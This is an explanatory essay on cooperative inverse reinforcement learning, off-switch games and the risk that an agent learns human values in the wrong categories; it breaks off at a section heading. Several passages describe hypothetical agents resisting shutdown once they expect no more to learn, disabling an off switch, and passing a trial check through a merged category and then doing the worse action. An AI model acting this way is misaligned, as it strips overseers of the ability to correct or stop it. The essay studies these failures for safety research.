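# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the risk of learning human values in the wrong categories

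## What is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and what is an ontology?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. The model is a game with two players, a person and an artificial agent. Both receive rewards from the person's reward function, but only the person knows the function, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the game as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to give a machine objectives that match those of the people around it. Later papers mostly call it an assistance game.

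The safety case for such agents relies on the expectation that they will eventually learn what people want. One objection is that an agent could predict human behaviour very well using a model of the world in which "human" or "happy" is not a natural category, and could then attribute to people values they do not hold. Stating this objection precisely requires defining both the game and an ontology, which is roughly the set of categories a model uses to describe the world.

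### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

A reward function assigns each combination of situation and action a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and the agent searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

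Writing the reward function is harder than it looks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. If the designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) cites Russell's 1998 definition, in which an observer must determine the reward function that an actor is optimising. The observer is given measurements of the actor's behaviour and sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment. That model already divides the world into states, so the observer does not learn this division from the actor.

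Observed behaviour rarely determines a single reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy. A large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps returning to one state, from which the next step leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The expert may value the first state, or may value one of the other two and return to the first only to get there.

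Their response was to keep a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. The prior is the set of probabilities the observer starts with, before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. Getting from one to the other requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assume that people tend to choose better actions, with some noise:

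P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a; R))

Here Q* is the total discounted reward the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. At α = 0 the choice is random, and when α is large the expert almost always takes the best action. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions together, and then by the prior, gives the posterior up to a constant.

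In this scheme the reward function is a latent variable, a quantity in a model that the observer never sees directly and has to infer from what it does see. Whether someone is happy is another example. A model's designer or its training can add any number of latent variables, and none of them is guaranteed to correspond to something people have a word for.

### Two flaws in plain IRL

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. One is that a robot that learns people want coffee in the morning, and adopts their reward function as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. The fix is to give the robot one fixed objective, maximising the person's reward, and to let learning change only its estimate of what that reward is.

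The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person performs the task efficiently, as though no robot existed. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A sensible person would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare supplies are, and mention what to do when the pot has sat on the heating plate too long. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or make a few bad cups under supervision. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the robot only watches the person perform the task. Putting both of them into one game lets the person teach and the robot ask questions.

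### The game, part by part

A CIRL game includes a person, an agent and a reward function. The papers write H for the person and R for both the agent and the reward function.

- S, a set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the agent.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the transition probabilities: how likely each next state s′ is, given the current state and what both players do.
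- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, fixes which reward function this particular person has.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, a number that depends on the state, both actions and θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities from which chance draws the first state and the reward parameter.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The game begins with a draw from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀, so the agent starts with a prior over what the person might want. At every step, both players see the current state, both act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, but the agent does not observe it. In the formal definition, the agent's policy takes only past states and actions as inputs. If the agent could see its rewards, it could often work out θ from them without studying the person.

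θ can be almost anything. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in a programming task it could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. The order of moves also varies between papers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a version in which the person moves first at each step and the agent sees the move before replying.

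Because the person and the agent share one reward function, the person gains by teaching and the agent gains by learning, so the designer does not have to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

### Why the agent's belief is enough

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any CIRL game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker.

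We can turn the game into a one-player problem by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator tells the agent what to do and gives the person a table listing an action for each possible value of θ. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which the actor never sees the full state, only observations that depend on it. The hidden state is the pair of world state and reward parameter, so a game with 1,000 world states and 20 possible values of θ becomes a POMDP with 20,000 hidden states. Every pair of policies in the game has a matching policy for the coordinator that earns the same total reward.

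The coordinator needs to remember only what the past reveals about θ, because the current state already contains everything else that affects the future. If two histories end in the same state and leave the same probabilities over θ, the same play is optimal after both, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ. The person knows the prior and has seen the same moves, so they can track that belief too and choose actions for their effect on it.

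This result describes the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a real person to follow a set policy. POMDPs are also hard to solve, and for years researchers solved assistance games only in toy worlds, with around ten or fewer possible values of θ. Laidlaw and colleagues took on a much larger problem, a building game based on Minecraft in which the agent helps build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. With a simulated builder, their agent cut the builder's block placements and removals from about 200 to 158 per house, while the share of the house completed rose from about 71% to 80%.

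### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a person and a robot who make office supplies. The state records how many paperclips and staples the person owns, and which round it is. The person moves first and can make two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of both. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the person cares about paperclips relative to staples. Making p paperclips and q staples earns

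θp + (1 − θ)q.

The robot starts with a uniform prior, so every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose the robot knows that the person will make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. The person makes two staples. The robot's posterior is now uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, and the robot acts exactly as if θ were 1/6. Ninety staples would earn 75 on average, fifty of each would earn 50, and ninety paperclips would earn 15, so the robot makes ninety staples.

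When no more evidence is coming, the agent should maximise the mean reward under its belief, which is why it can replace the whole range of values with the single number 1/6. Ramachandran and Amir proved the underlying result for IRL. Once the policy is fixed, the expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards at the states the agent will visit, and the weights do not depend on which reward function is true. So averaging the totals over all the candidate reward functions gives the same answer as computing one total from the average function. In the office game the reward is linear in θ, so averaging θ gives the average reward function.

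The spread of the robot's belief therefore doesn't affect its choice. A robot that is certain that θ is 1/6 makes the same number of staples as one that gives equal probability to everything from 0 to 1/3. Earlier in a game the spread can matter, because the agent may do better to choose an action for the information it will reveal.

The same example shows why people should teach. A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly better and, working alone, would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act as if alone would infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, settle on a mean of 0.25, and produce 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person gave up 0.02 at the start by making one of each, the robot would make fifty of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

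In the optimal solution, the person therefore makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Two staples followed by ninety more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by fifty of each is worth 51. These values are equal at θ = 41/92. The same comparison with paperclips gives the upper limit of 51/92.

In this example, both players describe the world in terms of paperclips and staples. The robot is unsure how much the person values each item, but it always assumes that "staple" is one of the person's categories.

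### What an ontology is

An ontology here is the set of categories a model uses to describe the world, a narrower meaning than in philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. The POMDP makes this definition exact. Given the actions an actor can take and the observations it can receive, an ontology consists of a set of possible world states and three sets of probabilities: how likely the world is to start in each state, how likely each action is to move it from one state to another, and how likely the actor is to make each observation in each state.

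A simple example is a vacuum cleaner that moves along a row of ten squares and has three actions: left, right and suck. Its only possible observations are "clean" and "dirty". In one possible ontology, a state consists of the cleaner's position and a list recording whether each square is clean, which makes 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 states. The cleaner starts on a random square, and each square is clean with probability one half. Moving changes the position by one unless the end of the row blocks it, and sucking cleans the current square nine times out of ten. The cleaner observes "clean" if its current square is clean and "dirty" otherwise.

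Most of this world is latent. The cleaner observes only whether its current square is clean or dirty, and it has to infer its position and the state of the other nine squares from a sequence of these observations. A reward function takes states as its input. "One point for each clean square" makes sense in this ontology because clean squares are part of its states. If a model's states contained no squares, someone would first have to explain which states count as having a clean square.

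*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses the same kind of model. The agent's body fixes its possible outputs and inputs, but the number of states in the model can vary. A model with n states consists of one n-by-n table of transition probabilities for each output, plus one table linking states to inputs. The cleaner's model would need three tables of 10,240 by 10,240 and one of 2 by 10,240. Another model of the same cleaner could have twelve states, or a billion, with the same three actions and two observations.

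### One set of states for two players

The CIRL game has only one set of states, S. Both players see the same states and know the same transition probabilities, and every reward function the agent considers is a function of those states. The agent can be uncertain about θ, but the game has no way to represent a person who divides the world differently from the agent.

Suppose a person thinks of a flat as tidy or untidy rooms, while the agent's model contains only squares with or without dirt on them. Whoever sets up the game has to choose one set of states, S, for both the person and the agent. If they choose the squares, the person in the game sees squares, knows how they change and has preferences about them. When the real person straightens a pile of books, which moves no dirt, the agent has to attribute the act to some value of θ or to noise.

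The players share one set of possible world states even in versions of the game that give them different information. Most earlier analysis assumed that both players see the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and gives the person and the assistant separate observations, so either may know things the other does not. Both sets of observations still depend on the shared set of states, so the players can disagree about which state they are in but not about which states are possible.

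Applied researchers make the same choice, usually without comment. In the Minecraft game, θ is a grid of blocks and the state contains a grid of the same kinds of block, so the goal is described in categories the agent already uses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a block-building task in which they treat two structures as the same state if they differ only in position or orientation. This is reasonable because they assume the person doesn't care about either, but it also means the modellers chose the categories for both players before the game began.

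*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) names the CIRL paper among approaches that largely neglect the possibility that a machine and a person have different concepts. Its opening example is a pedestrian waiting to cross a busy street who doesn't know what a bike lane is and happens to be standing in one. An observer who assumes that everybody sees the lane might conclude that the pedestrian is trying to get hit by a bicycle.

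## Why is the agent expected to learn what people want, and what depends on it?

The CIRL paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that if people give a purpose to a machine whose operation they cannot interfere with, they had better be sure it is the purpose they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that it is best to put no specific purpose into the machine, and to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". The paper does not prove this convergence, which is a hope for later machines. Its theorems describe the best play for two players who share a correct prior.

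Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, turned this hope into a research programme in the book *Human Compatible*. Russell states three principles for designing machines, quoted in Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2019). The machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences", it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior". The CIRL game is the formal model of all three principles.

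In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell explained the appeal of a machine that learns what people want. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to go to the airport, then learns that their child is in the emergency room. A car built in the usual way would still have the airport as its sole objective. If it instead treated the airport as a small part of what the passenger wants, it would have reason to ask before doing anything doubtful and to let the passenger switch it off. Russell counts everything people have ever written, filmed or broadcast as evidence of their preferences, so such a machine would have plenty to learn from.

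### When a Bayesian learner finds the truth

An agent with a prior over reward parameters learns by Bayes' rule. Take two candidates, θ₁ and θ₂. Each action a that the person takes multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that action:

P(θ₁ | a) / P(θ₂ | a) = [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] × [P(a | θ₁) / P(a | θ₂)]

If this goes on for long enough, the true value of θ will beat all the others, but only under certain conditions.

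The agent can learn the true value of θ only if its prior gives that value a probability above zero, however small. Suppose the truth starts at one in a million, and each action is twice as likely under the truth as under the alternatives. After twenty actions the odds are about even, and after forty they are about a million to one in favour of the truth. But a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The formal game avoids this problem because it draws θ from the same prior that the agent starts with. Real people's values aren't drawn from a designer's prior, so that prior could give them zero probability.

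The agent also needs a correct model of how values lead to behaviour, P(a | θ). Suppose a person takes whichever box is nearest in the cupboard, and the tea happens to be in front. An agent that assumes people choose by taste will mistakenly infer that the person likes tea, and will become more confident of this each morning it sees them take the tea.

The agent also needs data that distinguish the candidates. If θ₁ and θ₂ give the same probability to every action the agent sees, the ratio of those probabilities is always 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. An experiment in the CIRL paper shows how learning depends on the assumed link between what a person wants and what they do. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot steers itself for the second half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ, a number for how well the robot expects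 the person to steer. At λ = 0, the robot expects random steering whatever the person wants, so it learns nothing. When λ is very large, it expects perfect steering, but many values of θ have the same perfect path, so the person can't show which one is right. The robot lost the least reward at an intermediate value of λ.

Finally, the agent has to keep receiving informative data. An assistant that takes over making the coffee no longer sees how the person would have made it. If it takes over too early, its belief about what the person wants may stay wrong because it gets no data to correct it.

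### When the truth is missing

An agent can become almost certain of a hypothesis even when all the hypotheses it considers are false. Suppose someone drinks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest. The agent considers only two hypotheses and gives them equal probability at first. Either the person has no preference and drinks tea half the time, or the person strongly prefers tea and drinks it 90% of the time. After 100 mornings, 70 of them with tea, the agent's odds are about 1,260 to 1 that the person has no preference. After 200 mornings, 140 of them with tea, they are about 1.6 million to 1.

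In general, belief settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this closeness as the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens and the probability the hypothesis gave it. Here the divergence is about 0.08 for "no preference" and 0.15 for "strong preference". This small difference adds up every morning, so an agent can become almost certain of a false hypothesis simply because the others on its list predicted worse.

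### The off-switch game

A mistake about tea is harmless, but if a powerful agent learned the wrong thing, people would want some way to stop it. The hope is that uncertainty about their preferences gives the agent a reason to let them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when uncertainty provides that reason in *The Off-Switch Game*.

The robot has a plan that is worth some amount u to the person, but it does not know u. It can carry out the plan immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. The outcome is worth u if the plan is carried out and 0 if the robot is switched off.

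A perfectly rational person lets the plan go ahead exactly when u is positive, so if the robot waits, it gets u or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, even if it is quite confident which.

In Russell's example, a digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Neth (2025) works through the calculation in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

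All of this depends on Alice's answer carrying information about u. If lightning were as likely to switch Rob off before a good booking as before a bad one, Rob would gain nothing by waiting to see whether it struck.

Real people also make mistakes. Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. If the robot is 70% confident that the plan is good, then acting at once is worth

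0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

and waiting is worth

0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 10 = 6.5.

So the robot waits. But if it is 99% confident, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.4, because the person is more likely to block a good plan by mistake than to catch a bad one. The two options are equal at 95%, so with these stakes the robot waits only while its confidence is below the person's reliability.

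Now suppose the plan is actually worth −10, and the robot reached 99% confidence from a false hypothesis, as in the tea example. It acts, and the person loses 10. If it had waited, the person would have stopped it 19 times out of 20, and the average loss would have been 0.5. The robot can't tell this case from one where it is 99% confident and right, because its reasoning is the same in both.

In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

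Δ = σ² · E[π̇] − |μ| · Pr(C).

π̇ is how fast the person's chance of approving the plan rises as the plan gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting when its belief is wide and the person's choices track u closely. It loses when its best guess is far from zero and the person is likely to overrule it. If the robot is certain of u, then σ² is zero, and it has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

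Sometimes this is what people would want. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't avoid the problem by making the robot very unsure of everything, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open what happens when the robot's model is wrong or the game lasts more than one round.

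### Later versions of the game

Recent work has mostly weakened the original guarantee. Neth changes the hotel example so that Rob expects the booking to be worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking an Alice who never errs is worth 40.5. If Alice gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Rob is 90% confident that Alice would like the hotel. With stakes of +10 and −10, a robot that confident would still wait for an answer from someone who errs 5% of the time. In Neth's version, a booking that Alice wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want loses only 5, so Rob risks little by booking without asking.

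Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared waiting to gathering free information, which can never hurt an ideal decision-maker. Neth points out that a robot that waits also gives up the final decision. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, Rob would lose nothing by hearing her answer and would then book whatever she said. Neth also doubts that real agents would always value free information. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, and an agent unsure whether it will update correctly can have good reason to avoid evidence.

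The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers the task of writing down a correct reward function. Neth's most important point for the CIRL programme is that once people can send misleading signals, whether the agent defers to them depends on its prior over their preferences, and a good prior is presumably as hard to write down as a correct reward function. This seems right, and it also applies to the simple example above, where the result depends on whether the 99% was justified.

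The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, someone asks an assistant to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The assistant's code is written for one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns the following:

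| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| System is 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| System is 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 immediately, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and asks only about code for 2.0, which could crash the computer. So even with a perfectly rational person, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking.

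Giving the person more information does not reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues found a variant in which the assistant always asks a person who sees only the first digit of the version number, but asks less often when the person can see the whole number. Always asking is still an optimal policy if the assistant knows nothing useful that the person does not, or if it can tell the person everything it has seen. When the assistant acts without asking in these games, it does so because that earns them both a higher payoff. But the payoffs may leave out some of what the person cares about.

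*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate. It proves that the robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, and that with a less rational person, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the same two requirements, calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are informative, and adds that deference weakens when either fails.

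### Fully updated deference

All of these games end after one decision. In a longer game, the agent could also avoid being shut down, keep studying people, and act once it has learned all it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this the problem of fully updated deference.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, gives the example of an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the agent guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it can expect to achieve half of the possible value. If people left to themselves would achieve 80%, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But if the agent can stay on, find out which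 of the two people want and make that, it achieves all of the value, which is better than shutting down.

Once the agent has nothing left to learn, it maximises the mean reward under its final belief, as the robot in the office-supply game did. From then on it acts exactly like an agent with a fixed reward function and has the same reasons to resist shutdown. Yudkowsky adds that this can happen while the agent is still uncertain, as long as it expects no further evidence to settle its remaining doubts. If the agent can predict that it will reach that point, it already has a reason to protect itself.

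Whether this is a disaster depends on the agent's final belief. In Alexander's version of the bad case, the agent is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks people for their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. This agent was uncertain about people's preferences and learned about them by asking, as the programme recommends, but its hypotheses never included that people want to stay alive.

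### An error in the reward model

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can produce the same result. The original game assumes that the agent knows how the reward depends on θ and lacks only the value of θ. Carey relaxed this assumption.

In Carey's basic scenario, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can take a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ to the person, or a safe one, worth 1. The risky action is slightly better if θ is 0, but it is worth −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the agent's code makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the faulty agent always takes the risky action, regardless of what the person tells it about θ. A faulty agent meets a person with θ = 1 in 5% of games. Those games contribute −2.5 to the expected value of the whole game, which is therefore about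 −1 even if everything else goes perfectly.

A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it. Carey then tried making the agent always shut down on command. This makes the game worth playing again: the person can order the safe action, shut the agent down if it disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. But if the agent can find a way to keep the person from ever using the button, it does so and the losses return. If the agent is rewarded for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. Making it indifferent to shutdown works if avoiding the button leaves it even slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button brings some small gain, such as reusing the button's parts.

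Carey explains that the earlier theorems assume the agent has the correct posterior over θ. If the reward model or the prior contains an error, the posterior is wrong and "will not converge toward the true value".

Carey gives an example, unrelated to rewards, in which a safeguard proposed by other researchers fails. Under the safeguard, the agent follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey imagines an agent that puts two different actions, a better one and a worse one, into a single category, and does the worse one whenever it decides to do "the action". The better action could even be shutting down. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the better action. The agent records that the person ordered "the action", as it predicted, and passes the test with a perfect score. After the trial,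 it does the worse action forever.

Carey concluded that a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, so it should work even if the prior, the reward function or the agent's categories contain errors. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately. Some recent proposals also try to make deference depend less on what the agent has learned about people's values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a separate reward for keeping its off switch working, and proves that an agent can accept correction without being beneficial, and vice versa. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but has the person send a shutdown command along with the information about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) does not try to learn the person's reward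 function, and studies when people with limited time should check on the agent.

### Does an agent with correct beliefs need an off switch?

In a newsletter, Shah gives Yudkowsky and Carey the same answer. If the agent's belief about the reward function is right, then by the time it has nothing left to learn, it should know that people do not like to be killed and do like to be happy. Maximising the mean reward under that belief should lead to good outcomes, so being able to switch the agent off matters much less. Both criticisms are worrying only if designers cannot write down a reasonable prior over reward functions, which Shah called "quite a strong claim". That claim is less strong if an agent can predict people very well without having "killed" as one of its categories.

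Shah was also less worried than Yudkowsky about an agent that disables its off switch so that it can keep learning. If the safest thing it knows how to do is nothing, it may do nothing until it has worked out why people wanted to shut it down, which Shah did not consider a catastrophe. Shah thought the really bad outcomes come from an agent that is confident in the wrong reward function because of misspecification. Shah added that the fault could lie in the agent's model of how values produce behaviour, even if its prior is fine, but was unsure whether this was part of Yudkowsky's argument.

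To avoid leaving out the true hypothesis, Russell proposes that the agent never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. In Shah's summary, the agent would start with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complex ones when the simple ones explain the data badly. In the limit it might reach a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Shah thought this could work in principle, but that it might take far too much computation and that it was unclear how it would handle changes in people's preferences over time. According to Shah, Russell wants more research on both problems.

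Carey's example of the two actions suggests another difficulty. Russell's agent adds hypotheses when its current ones predict badly, but Carey's agent predicts perfectly, so it would never add any. Starting with a universal prior might not help, since such a prior also includes every false hypothesis that predicts equally well.

Alex Turner, who had worked at Russell's research centre, raised a related problem in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a 2019 review of the book. Turner grants that Russell partly deals with fully updated deference by making sure the truth is among the hypotheses and letting the agent add new features to its model. Turner also expects the agent's model of the world to keep improving, because good predictions are useful to it. But the agent has to find a person in that model before it can learn the person's preferences. The designers would have to point to "this person"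 inside a model that does not exist yet and that will probably divide up the world differently than they do. If they point to something slightly different, the agent will learn the preferences of something other than the person.

In 2022 Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in comments that Alexander published. Russell said that the agent starts from a weak prior and gradually converges, acting cautiously and asking permission. It could become completely certain of a terrible reward function only if the designers had ruled out all the alternatives. Even if the prior left out the true reward function, it might include one so close that people would still get 99.9% of the possible value, far more than they could achieve by themselves. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write down will end up with a mean reward function very far from human values, and that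 maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky proved his case. Alexander declined to judge between them, but suggested that Yudkowsky is right if the agent can end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise.

Russell's first point is weaker than it looks. The agent in the tea example became almost certain of a falsehood because the true hypothesis was missing, even though nobody had ruled out all the alternatives. In his 99.9% figure, Russell measures how far the agent is from the truth by how much value people would lose. But Bayes' rule favours whichever hypothesis best predicts what people do, and a hypothesis can predict this nearly as well as the true one and still lose people a lot of value when the agent acts on it, as with Carey's agent, which predicted every order it received but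 chose the worse action every time.

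## How can a model predict people well and still have the wrong categories?

Carey's agent went wrong because its model had one category where the person had two. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, made a more general version of this point in 2019, commenting on the newsletter in which Shah had answered Yudkowsky and Carey. Shah had relied on an agent with correct beliefs knowing that people do not like to be killed. Steiner replied that an agent could model the world in a way that predicts it as well as the ordinary human way does, or better, and still attribute undesirable values to the other player in the CIRL game. Step by step, the argument is:

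1. The agent works out the person's reward function inside its own model of the world, so that function can only refer to the model's categories.
2. The agent favours models that predict its observations well.
3. A model can predict people at least as well as people's own way of thinking does, without having "human" or "killed" among its natural categories.
4. Such a model can credit the person with values the person does not hold.
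5. No observation counts against a model that predicted it as well as any other model did.
6. Therefore the agent can run out of things to learn and still not know that people do not want to be killed.

A category is natural in a model if the model uses it to make predictions. A model that contained only atoms could in principle identify dead people using a list of every arrangement of atoms that counts as a dead person, but nothing would prompt the agent to make that list.

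Shah answered that an ontological failure in the reward function certainly counts as an incorrect belief about the reward function. On that reading, Steiner had described one more kind of wrong belief, which Shah had already said would be a problem. Steiner did not dispute that the outcome would be bad, but was "a little leery" of calling a model wrong when it makes the same predictions as the right one. Calling it wrong might lead readers to conclude that a sensible universal prior and a lot of data would get rid of wrong ontologies. They might also expect an agent with a wrong ontology to do something obviously stupid because of a mistake they would never make themselves.

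This is partly a dispute about a word, but the word matters. Someone who wrongly believes that a shop is open until six will discover the mistake on finding the door locked at half past five. An agent gets no such correction if its false belief never leads to a false prediction about anything it will see. Shah's argument still holds as a conditional: if the agent's belief about the reward function is right, things should go well. Shah expected trouble if designers couldn't write down a reasonable prior, or perhaps if the agent had the wrong model of how values produce behaviour. But a prior can look reasonable and still give plenty of weight to a rival model that predicts just as well.

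### The intentional stance

Steiner's baseline is the ordinary human way of thinking about people, which Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called the intentional stance. Taking this stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, and then expects it to act on both. The alternatives are the physical stance, in which people predict from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which they assume it will work as its designer intended. With the design stance, people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

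The intentional stance is a very efficient way to predict people. In one of Dennett's examples, an observer hears a woman on the phone tell the caller, who is bringing the boss to dinner, to pick up some wine on the way. The observer can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Predicting this from physics would mean calculating every turn and near-collision on the route.

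The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected that some beings might not need the shortcut. Suppose Martians are so good at physics that they can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict closing share prices days ahead, without thinking of anybody as wanting to buy or sell. These Martians closely resemble the agent in Steiner's argument. Dennett replied that they would be missing something real. When a broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers. But countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, because they are all ways of ordering 500 shares.

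So there is a pattern for an agent to find. But Dennett allows that the Martians might predict humanity's whole future without finding it, and Steiner's argument requires only that possibility.

Dennett gives a reason to think rival interpretations are rarer than Steiner fears. The internal states of a simple thermostat could be about the temperature of a room, the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what an engineer connects it to. If the thermostat can also see people shivering, hear complaints and shop around for fuel, far fewer interpretations fit. Dennett thought that for something as complicated as a human, radically different interpretations that work equally well matter in theory but are negligible in practice. This is only partly reassuring, because Dennett was comparing interpretations that all credit people with beliefs and desires, and the agent's model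 doesn't have to. The interpretations also only have to fit what people have done so far, and a powerful agent will be able to do things nobody has done.

To learn what people value, an agent would need human categories for everything they care about as well as for the people themselves. It could keep its best predictive model, which Steiner calls its "native ontology" in *The AI is the model*, and add a rule that certain objects in it are people with desires. In *the artificial intentional stance*, Steiner explains why this isn't enough, using the example of someone who wants to eat a strawberry. The rule gives the agent the categories of person and desire, but the native ontology may describe the strawberry and the eating only as chemistry, while people think of a strawberry as something they can pick, buy or eat.

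Training the agent to predict better will not give it human categories, because the best predictor is the native ontology that the designers were trying to avoid. Designers could limit the agent's computing power so that it has to take shortcuts, but Steiner doubts that it would take the same ones people do. People's own theories of psychology have changed over history, so more than one shortcut can work.

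### Two sets of values, one pattern of behaviour

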